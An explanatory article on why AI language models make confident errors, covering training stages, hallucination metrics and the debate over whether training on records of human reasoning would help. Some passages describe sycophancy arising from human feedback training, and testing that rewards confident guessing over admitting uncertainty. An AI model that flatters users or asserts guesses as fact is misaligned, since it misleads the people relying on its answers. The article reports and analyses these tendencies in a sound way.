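# Why AI language models sound convincing when they are wrong, and whether training them on human reasoning helps

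## How language models are trained and how confident errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large collection of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They write grammatical, assured prose on almost any subject, and it sounds just as assured when the content is wrong. Researchers usually call a plausible false statement from a model a hallucination. They disagree about why models hallucinate and whether training on human reasoning would reduce hallucinations, and they do not all count the same things as errors.

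In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, but their wording gave no sign of it. When a person writes that a particular fund trades in New York, the detail is some evidence that the claim is true, because few people would make it up. But a language model can produce an invented detail as easily as a true one.

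*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes a longer test. The checkers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news summary. The answers were mostly right. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July, and several chatbots changed their answer about England's last major football trophy from one day to another. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thought the real problem was that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether an answer was right or out of date.

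### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of *T* tokens, training pushes down a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the formula with the sign reversed, as something to maximise, and averages it over the whole collection. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6.

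The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Training on a sentence that names Sydney as the capital of Australia raises the probability of "Sydney" in the same way that training on a correct sentence raises the probability of "Canberra". The model favours the right answer if the training text supports it more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

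This also partly explains why language models are more fluent than accurate. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in almost every document, so a model can learn them and apply them to new sentences. A person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only in a single obituary. A model can learn the format of a date of birth and write one for anybody, even if it hasn't learned the correct date. Kalai and colleagues expect pretrained models to make few errors on recurring patterns and many on facts that appear only once.

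A pretrained model only continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train it further on a smaller, curated set of instructions paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting words, but now it predicts the words of the answer given the instruction. It picks up the manner of someone who answers questions, and people who write example answers presumably know what they are talking about most of the time. However, imitation does not reliably add knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the PGGB paper, cites work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it.

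*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that many things people want from an answer, such as tone or politeness, have no single correct version to imitate. Human feedback training (often called RLHF) uses comparisons instead. People look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, is trained on these choices to predict which answers people prefer, and further training shifts the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. An answer's score drops if raters notice an error, but may stay high if the answer reads well and they miss it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* attributes sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, to this stage. However, the 2025 preprint lists human feedback training among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and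 conspiracy theories.

Reasoning training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or computer code. The model writes intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, and then an answer. The simplest version uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the change as replacing human preferences with a deterministic check. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. This stage rewards correctness directly, but only on questions that have an answer key or a working test.

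### Fluency, correctness, confidence and calibration

Fluent text is grammatical, coherent and suited to the occasion, but it is correct only if what it says is true of the world. Current models are fluent nearly all the time, so fluency cannot separate their good answers from their bad ones. For this reason, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reject it as a test of hallucination in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*

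Stated confidence is what an answer conveys about how far to trust it, either as a number ("80% sure") or a phrase ("I think, but check this"). Most answers include neither, and readers take a bare assertion as confident. Kim and colleagues likewise count a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. A confident error is therefore a false answer given with no sign of doubt. Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A hedged guess falls between a confident error and an abstention, and studies differ on how to classify it.

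Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. It can't be judged from a single answer. The table below gives invented figures for two models, each with 100 answers at each level of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Share correct, well-calibrated model | Share correct, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 45% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% |

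The overconfident model's answers are more accurate when its stated confidence is higher, so the confidence figures carry some information, but they are too high by 15, 20 and 25 percentage points. The average gap, 20 points, is a simple form of expected calibration error. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the usual version of this measure is biased and depends on how many confidence bands the researcher chooses, and uses a smoothed version instead.

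Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration using the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning passes this test, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

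Showing that a model's internal probabilities are well calibrated does little to show that the confidence expressed in its prose is. Suppose a pretrained model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but if the program then picks one date at random and prints it, the reader sees a statement with no sign of doubt and a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

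### Three kinds of question

Some questions contain everything needed to answer them. One example in the 2025 preprint is "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?" Anyone who spells out the word can see that the answer is one. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and two other chatbots did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. These errors occur partly because models process text as tokens rather than letters.

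Other questions need a remembered fact. In the same preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model cannot work out a birthday from other facts, however carefully it reasons, so it should abstain if it has not stored the date and cannot find it in an outside source.

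A model that answers such a question wrongly may still have the fact. Kim and colleagues reworded questions without adding hints and also varied the instructions and the settings for generating text. Some wrong answers became right, which suggests that the model had the fact in some usable form but failed to produce it the first time. They call these errors semantic illusions and use confabulation only for confident errors that persist through every variation. The distinction depends on how many variations are tried, since one more rewording could always bring out the right answer, but in their tests the labels settled after about ten paraphrases.

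Some questions have no answer because they ask about something that does not exist or leave out something essential. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test using 200 invented microbe names. The researchers asked 57 models to classify them and explicitly allowed the reply "NA" for an unknown species. About a third of the 11,399 responses still assigned a made-up species to a group. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model, gpt-5-nano, to 92% for the worst, llama-3.2-3b-instruct.

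In a test of abstention, how good an answer "I don't know" is depends on the kind of question. *I-CALM* (2026) separates questions that have a verifiable answer, which the model may not know, from questions where withholding an answer is the right response. "I don't know" earns full marks when the question is about an invented microbe, but when the question asks for a real person's birthday, it is better than a wrong date and worse than the right one.

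### Counting the errors

Take an invented example in which two models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them. Model B abstains on 35.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 40% | about 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions without a right answer from the model | 100% | about 22% |

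Model A has higher accuracy, the figure most league tables report, so a developer who wants to rank well has reason to prefer a model that guesses. Model B does better on every measure of errors. How much better depends on the denominator, which varies among published "hallucination rates". The bottom row uses the rate from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. It can be high even for a model that is seldom wrong overall. A model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions has a rate of 100%.

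Two real models resemble the invented pair. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted (26 out of every 48), so abstaining removed many wrong answers but did not make the remaining answers trustworthy.

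A model that declines every question makes no errors, but it also gives no right answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two small models that each answered 38.8% of questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B gave hallucinated responses to 30% of questions and Gemma-2-9B to almost 59%, because Llama abstained more often. Three other models in the same test declined about half of the questions or more, which the researchers consider too many. To account for this trade-off, Jackson and colleagues subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of right answers and express the result as a percentage of all questions. Model A would score 20 and Model B 45. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed fourth among 36 models when the test came out in November 2025. The best of those models scored 4.8.

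Scores have risen a great deal since. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, but the test has been revised, so this score is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46. If the formula is unchanged, Fable gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. The choice of measure has also confused the press. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate.

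Grading can also introduce errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a program that compares the model's words with a stored answer may reject a correct answer missing from the key. Examples of hallucination also go out of date. UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки* relays a *Nature* news report on researchers who repeated 50 well-known findings about model behaviour on 20 models. They found that the newest models had almost stopped inventing academic references, for years the standard example of hallucination. Their analysis is a blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

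### The trouble with "hallucination"

In people, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, but a language model that gives a false answer perceives nothing. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. One reason, given in *Confabulation* (2024), is that the word does not suggest sensory experience or consciousness. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) argues for "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. That word covers true statements as well as false ones, so it suits an account of pretraining but is of little help for counting errors.

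The disagreement over what "hallucination" includes is more damaging for measurement. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five leading conferences, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. When the team re-tested existing hallucination detectors, the detectors flagged answers that already expressed doubt more readily than they flagged confident errors.

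## The view that text shows what people concluded, not how they judged

One explanation for language models' confident errors is that most published writing records what people concluded, not how they judged whether they were right. A mathematician may spend a month on approaches that fail and then write four pages about the one that succeeded. A model trained on those pages can learn what a finished proof looks like, but not how the mathematician noticed that the earlier attempts were going wrong. On this view, models learn the confident tone of finished writing but not the doubting and checking that came before it, which people rarely write down.

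### The process gap

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of this view in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They call a finished text a trace of the activity that produced it. That activity includes early drafts, abandoned attempts, arguments with collaborators and a slowly growing sense of which moves are promising. Models learn from finished papers, published code and edited images, which rarely record any of this. Richardson and colleagues call the difference between producing the outputs of thinking and doing the thinking the "process gap". They argue that more text of the same kind cannot close the gap, because it does not record the process either.

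They also argue that people learn to paint or prove theorems by trying, failing and revising, not by looking at finished paintings or reading completed proofs. They conclude that a person or machine that has only the finished work is unlikely to acquire the competence behind it, even if it can reproduce the work.

The argument applies particularly well to doubt. Someone who cannot answer a question usually writes nothing, so the text on any subject comes mostly from people who knew the answer or thought they did. An encyclopedia gives a scientist's date of birth, but it doesn't describe an editor trying to remember the date, feeling unsure and looking it up. Text like this gives a model many dates to learn from but very few examples of people deciding whether they know one. Fuller records of human thinking would not supply a missing date, but a model might learn from them when to check.

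However, people do publish some of the process behind their conclusions. Programmers' repositories keep successive versions of a program, and online forums preserve wrong answers along with the replies that correct them. Richardson and colleagues themselves list version histories, decision logs and reviewers' reports among the records a research project can leave. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate how much of a training collection consists of such records.

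### Weak and strong equivalence

Richardson and colleagues describe what models lack by adapting a distinction from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. A calculator and a schoolchild who both answer 391 to 17 × 23 are weakly equivalent on that problem. Pylyshyn's strong equivalence also required the same step-by-step procedure, running on the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think this is too strict for comparing a brain with a computer, so they rename it "hard equivalence". They use "strong equivalence" for an intermediate standard, which requires two systems to share seven features of process but lets each implement them in its own way.

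Of the seven features, engagement with uncertainty is the most relevant to confident error. A solver who has it can tolerate not knowing, recognises badly posed problems, and does not settle on a confident answer that the situation doesn't justify. Trial and revision is also relevant, since people who drop a failed attempt have noticed that it failed. The other five are returning to a problem over time, responding to the material, deciding which problems are worthwhile, answering to other people, and changing as a result of the work.

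Richardson and colleagues then rate nine kinds of AI system, from the prompting methods of 2022 to agents that modify themselves. They judge that all nine appear to engage with uncertainty but none actually does. Coding agents, for example, ask about some vague instructions but mostly guess. Richardson and colleagues don't count calibration or abstention as engagement either, because both treat not knowing as a reason to withhold an answer rather than a state in which a solver can keep working.

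That standard is stricter than the problem of confident error requires. If a model said "I don't know" every time it would otherwise have been wrong, it would make no confident errors. Few users would care whether it had engaged with its uncertainty, so weak equivalence to a careful person would be enough for them. The missing process would still matter if models needed it to hedge reliably on unfamiliar questions, but Richardson and colleagues have not tested this.

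Richardson and colleagues do propose a way to test part of this view, which they call a process audit. In one task, people and machines get a problem that seems to have a single answer but lacks the information needed to reach one. The examiner scores whether the solver notices this, considers other ways to frame the problem and holds off from a confident answer. A solver with a worse answer can therefore get a higher score. They predict that a system designed to implement one of the features will outscore the system it replaces, even after the examiner adjusts for answer quality.

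### What a model can work out from finished solutions

The process gap argument assumes that a model cannot learn a procedure from text that leaves the procedure out. But predicting a finished text accurately may require doing some of the work that produced it. If a model has to predict the next number in millions of different worked solutions, it cannot memorise them all, and it may have to calculate the number to keep getting it right.

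Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this on school mathematics problems that they generated with a program. They trained small models from scratch on these problems alone, so the models could not have learned the test questions from internet text. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another. For instance, the number of film studios at Central High might equal the number of daypacks in each dance studio plus the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio. The sentences come in random order, and some quantities are irrelevant to the question. To keep the numbers small, they replaced every result with its remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7.

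The harder set of problems had at least 90 trillion solution patterns. The main model, a version of the older GPT-2 with about 100 million adjustable numbers, could not have memorised them. The researchers also kept the test patterns out of the training data.

The training solutions contained only the necessary calculations, in a workable order. They did not show the planning, which is deciding, before the first calculation, which quantities the answer depends on. The model still solved 99% of new problems of the same kind as its training problems. It could also solve longer ones. For example, Ye and colleagues trained it on harder problems with at most 21 operations and tested it on problems with 28 to 32. The model almost always left out unnecessary calculations, which suggests that it had identified the necessary ones before it began to write.

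Ye and colleagues looked for this planning with probes, which are small models that predict a particular fact from the larger model's internal activity. They found that the model had already computed which quantities it needed before it wrote the first word of the solution. Even before the question appeared, it had computed with good accuracy which quantities depended on which others, including irrelevant ones. None of the training solutions contained this information. A probe can't show that the model uses the information it finds, but the short solutions suggest that the model did use the list of necessary quantities.

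So a model can learn more from text than the text records, but this doesn't show that models learn how people judge uncertain matters. Every problem in the experiment had one answer, every training solution was correct, and the program could generate as many examples as the model needed. Medical cases and historical disputes don't meet these conditions. The model's procedure also wasn't entirely human, since few people would map every dependency before hearing the question. Ye and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply directly to GPT-4 or to harder mathematics.

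Their results on mistakes support the process view in one respect. The researchers could sometimes predict an error from the model's internal activity before it began writing its answer. But the solutions followed a fixed format with no place for doubt, so a wrong step looked like a right one. The model had learned to plan without seeing a written plan, but nothing in its training encouraged it to flag a likely mistake.

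### Recording how people think

If ordinary text leaves out too much of how people judge, developers could try to collect what is missing. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes a programme for doing so. The title refers to mental functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, including cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, social and common-sense reasoning, emotional intelligence and the ability to leap from observations to a new explanation.

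They also include metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, which is the most relevant to confident error. It covers knowing one's abilities and limits, tracking progress against expectations and choosing a strategy for a new task. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people often misjudge their own abilities, but think these misjudgments often make sense as inferences from limited evidence. They say current models consistently overestimate their own abilities.

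Mineault and colleagues illustrate the problem with chess. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web page for practising three endgames, each winnable in one move, and gave each model ten attempts. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for the board and pieces, but they did not complete the task reliably, most often because the endgames were invalid. In one position it was White's turn although Black was in check, which the rules do not allow. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. They also gave Claude Code, a programming agent, repeated feedback, but it did not change its strategy. They argue that a novice programmer would at least have checked that the page did its job. They expect that newer models may no longer fail on this example.

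Their statistical evidence concerns long tasks. Suppose that a solver runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Let *t*₈₀ be the length of task that the solver completes 80% of the time, and *t*₅₀ the length that it completes half the time. Then

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The ratio is lower if the risk falls as the work goes on. Mineault and colleagues find a ratio of about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos, *t*₅₀ rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio did not change. Mineault and colleagues think people do better partly because metacognition lets them recover from errors.

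The average risk could also fall over time because some people are much better at the task than others. The weaker ones mostly fail early, which leaves the stronger ones still working, so the average falls even if nobody ever repairs a mistake. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the ratio alone.

Mineault and colleagues want to collect three kinds of data. For the first, scientists would fit models of human thinking to large amounts of behaviour, infer the hidden steps and turn them into training data. The second, process-tracing data, would record where people look, how they move a mouse or what they say when asked to think aloud. The third would pair recordings of brain activity with what the person was doing at the time. Mineault and colleagues reason that brain activity causes both the text people write and other behaviour, such as eye movements. Many thought processes could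 have produced the same text. Eye movements can rule some of them out if they carry information the text does not, and brain recordings measure the activity itself.

There is little evidence so far that this would improve language models. Mineault and colleagues say that think-aloud descriptions have already helped in training, but the work they cite, by Luo and colleagues, used automated judgments of mathematical steps, not transcripts of people thinking. Mineault and colleagues also cite studies in which training on brain activity improved audio and video models on some semantic and social tasks. Developers may also fail to notice the deficits. Mineault and colleagues looked at 37 tests that developers reported with three leading models and found that the tests usually focused on abilities such as planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions they named tested flexibility and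 social reasoning, not metacognition.

They suggest about 500 hours of well-labelled data as a first milestone. The number comes from neuroscience, where datasets of roughly that size have proved useful to many other researchers. They say that nobody yet has the scaling laws needed to estimate how much data would change a language model's behaviour. They would use the milestone to decide whether to collect far more. They call it "an empirical question" whether such training would give models the missing abilities, and they acknowledge that ordinary AI research might remove the deficits first.

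### Form and meaning

The idea that text leaves out something essential is older than today's chatbots. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk. But when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has encountered only the words and never sticks or bears.

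In 2024, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal linguistic competence, which is command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. Largely separate networks in the human brain support the two kinds of competence. Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had become much better at formal competence than at functional competence.

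Bender and Koller think text lacks a connection to the world, whereas Richardson and colleagues think it lacks a record of the work behind people's conclusions. Think-aloud transcripts would supply some of that record, but they are still text, so they would not answer Bender and Koller's objection. The experiment by Ye and colleagues doesn't answer it either, because their model could solve a problem about backpacks without any link between the word and a real backpack.

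### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) bring together many of these complaints in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a walk along a network of words that does not separate true continuations from false ones. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from perception to the weighing of values, and argue that models do something fundamentally different at each. People can monitor their uncertainty and withhold judgment, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that models have no metacognition at all, so a model that writes "I'm not sure" is not reporting an internal signal. They regard hallucination as a consequence of how models are designed.

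Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the result "Epistemia". Plausible language replaces evaluation, and users feel that they have an answer although nobody has judged it. They draw on psychology to explain why users accept this. People treat fluency and confidence as signs of credibility. In a mock trial, for example, jurors found more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. This habit is reasonable where confident speakers usually know more. Richardson and colleagues make a similar point about academic writing. Writing a clear theoretical paper used to require much of the thinking it reported, so the text was some evidence that the thinking had happened. They say AI tools have weakened that link, and they disclose that they used such tools to help draft their own paper.

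Epistemia is difficult to test because it does not depend on error rates. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that it persists even when a model's answers are accurate and its confidence is well calibrated, so a change in the hallucination rate would not be evidence for or against it. The claim is mainly about what users stop doing when a finished answer is available.

Their claims about the models themselves are easier to test. They write that models cannot refrain from judging, yet OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half the questions in SimpleQA. They could answer that an abstention is also predicted text. The dispute would then be about whether anything inside a model tracks how likely the model is to be wrong. Ye and colleagues found predictable mistakes in a small model, which suggests that something inside it sometimes tracks this likelihood.

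### Judging news outlets

The term comes from an earlier experiment that Quattrociocchi also worked on. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites against set criteria. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

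The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini called 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models wrongly rejected right-leaning outlets more often than others. Loru and colleagues think extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so a model may reject a legitimate right-leaning outlet because it shares some of the vocabulary. They do not take the errors as a sign of partisan preference.

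Loru and colleagues also gave models only the web address. They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model gives a label to the wrong outlets or misses outlets that deserve it. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. GPT-4o mini did almost as well without the page, so it may not rely much on the page when it has it. But someone who knows the BBC can also call its website reliable without opening it, and Loru and colleagues did not give people the same test. Judging an outlet by its remembered reputation is often sensible, although it would fail for a new outlet or one that had recently changed hands.

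To compare people with AI agents, the researchers recruited 50 adults with no training in assessing credibility. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them and judged several Italian news sites after looking at each site's homepage and up to two articles. A system of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. Some sites blocked the agents, so the comparison covered 27 outlets. Both groups put factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, while the people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

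The people's verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's. The agents identified all the unreliable outlets, but they also rejected 77% of those that people had rated reliable. The experiment fits poorly with the theory. One of the theory's proponents wrote in a Scientific American essay, "Where a human judges, a model correlates." But in the experiment, the people relied on style, a surface cue, while the agents favoured a criterion that professional fact-checkers use.

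Loru and colleagues suggest that the agents' preference may come from fact-checking material in the training data, and that people's emphasis on accuracy probably reflects real comprehension. Their data consist of rankings and verdicts, which cannot settle either point, and they describe their evidence about how the models work as indirect. The experiment shows that a model can agree with experts about unreliable outlets while using different criteria from ordinary readers, but not that the readers judged better.

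### The model and the practice around it

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept that plausible text can displace judgment, but they think Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the wrong comparison. The comparison is between a person with a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that help correct mistakes, and a bare model without the search tools, instructions and users that normally surround it. Cabitza and Colombo argue that much of the difference between the two comes from this choice of comparison.

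Cabitza and Colombo also object to comparing people and language models stage by stage. For example, Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare the splitting of text into tokens with human perception and show how far the splitting falls short. Cabitza and Colombo liken this to comparing the movement of a pen with the interpretation of the legal argument written with it. Writing the argument may require both, but that does not make the pen's movement a poor form of interpretation.

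Human judgment is also worse than the comparison suggests. People mistake correlations for causes, express badly calibrated confidence and fail to suspend judgment when they should. Science is often reliable anyway because written records, replication and critical reviewers expose errors. Astronomers can learn from a telescope, which perceives nothing, because they have procedures for checking and interpreting what it shows. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore assess the whole practice around a model, from the request it is given to the person who takes responsibility for using its answer.

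Cabitza and Colombo give the example of two clinicians who use the same language model. One just asks it a question. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and points out conflicts between sources. This clinician must also verify and sign each claim before it enters the medical record. The model may work the same way in both cases, but the second clinician can trace a claim to its source and challenge it. For them, the central problem is text that looks like knowledge but has lost this connection to evidence and criticism. They call this problem "epistemic schizologia". It can affect even a true statement, for instance one that presents a disputed interpretation as settled.

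Their objection shows that we cannot conclude, just because a model has no beliefs, that people cannot gain knowledge by using it. But Cabitza and Colombo agree that the model has no lived experience, purposes or responsibility of its own. It could give both clinicians the same false sentence in the same assured tone, though the second would have a better chance of catching the error.

The objection also does little to weaken the claim about a process gap. Richardson and colleagues count answering to other people as part of intelligence, so they do not confine judgment to a single mind. And if training text rarely records how people judge, that is true however we compare people with models.

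The two sides also disagree about search tools and similar additions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call them partial mitigations and warn that they can make matters worse by making answers more persuasive. Cabitza and Colombo think such tools can improve the practice by connecting the text to documents and checks. Neither side reports an experiment on this point. The careful clinician is hypothetical, and a real clinician with dozens of entries to sign each day might stop opening the sources.

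## The view that training and testing reward confident guessing

Another explanation for confident errors is that language models are rewarded for guessing, like students taking an exam in which a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. In a September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argue that pretraining produces some false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true, and that later training fails to remove them because the tests developers compete on reward guessing.

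### From judging statements to producing them

The argument starts with judging whether a statement is valid, which is an easier task than writing. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is an error. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, has to tell the two kinds apart. It can learn to check spelling, but it has much more trouble with the claim that Colin Merivale was born on 29 August, because the date can't be worked out from the name.

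Any language model can serve as the classifier. It gives every possible statement some probability, so we can treat a statement as "judged valid" if its probability is above a cut-off. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1 divided by the number of plausible errors, and prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes a statement.
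- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of the half-and-half test that the model gets wrong when it serves as the classifier ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors.
- δ concerns the statements that the model judges valid. It is the difference between the probability the model gives them in total and the share of the training text they make up.

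Suppose a model misjudges 10% of the test items, there are 100 plausible errors for every valid statement, and δ is 0.01. Then at least 18% of what it writes will be wrong (2 × 0.10 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.18).

The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mix in the test. If the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/|E|, the classifier accepts it. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears there. The classifier can also reject true statements that the model considers improbable. If such statements are common in the training text and δ is small, improbable statements must be about as common in the model's own output. True statements can't account for all of these, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so most of the rest must be false.

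A small δ is a weak form of calibration, and pretraining tends to produce it. If the model gave the accepted statements too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would lower the loss, so training would move in that direction. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, which shows good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

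The proof applies whether or not the model predicts one word at a time, and whatever its internal design. It assumes a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error, so a biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. Real training text contains falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues expect to push error rates above the bound. They do not calculate the bound for any chatbot, so the proof explains why errors should occur but does not predict how many a given chatbot will make.

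### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the preprint replaces the classifier's error rate with the singleton rate, which is easier to calculate. The singleton rate is sr = |S|/*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples and *S* is the set of questions that the training text answers exactly once. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

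The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the model's training data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It does not imply that the model forgets whatever appeared there only once. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds in a day, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list. Turing's method puts the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list at about 20%. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. The model has no basis for answering questions about those, and if it names a date anyway, it will almost always be wrong.

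The full statement, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here |E<sub>c</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday, and "min" means the smallest such number for any question. The third term shrinks slowly as the number of training examples grows. With a singleton rate of 20%, a δ of zero and a million training examples, the minimum error rate guaranteed by the bound is only about 8%. With 100 million examples it is 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly as high as it could be, because a model that memorised every birthday it saw and guessed dates evenly across the calendar for everyone else would have an error rate close to the singleton rate.

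The theorem allows for training text in which people admit that they don't know a date. A model that imitates such text will say "I don't know" about as often as the writers did, so if the text consisted mostly of these admissions, the model would rarely guess. This partly supports the idea that models need more records of human doubt. But the writers were describing gaps in their own knowledge, so a model that copied them could still guess the birthday of someone the writers knew well but the model had never read about.

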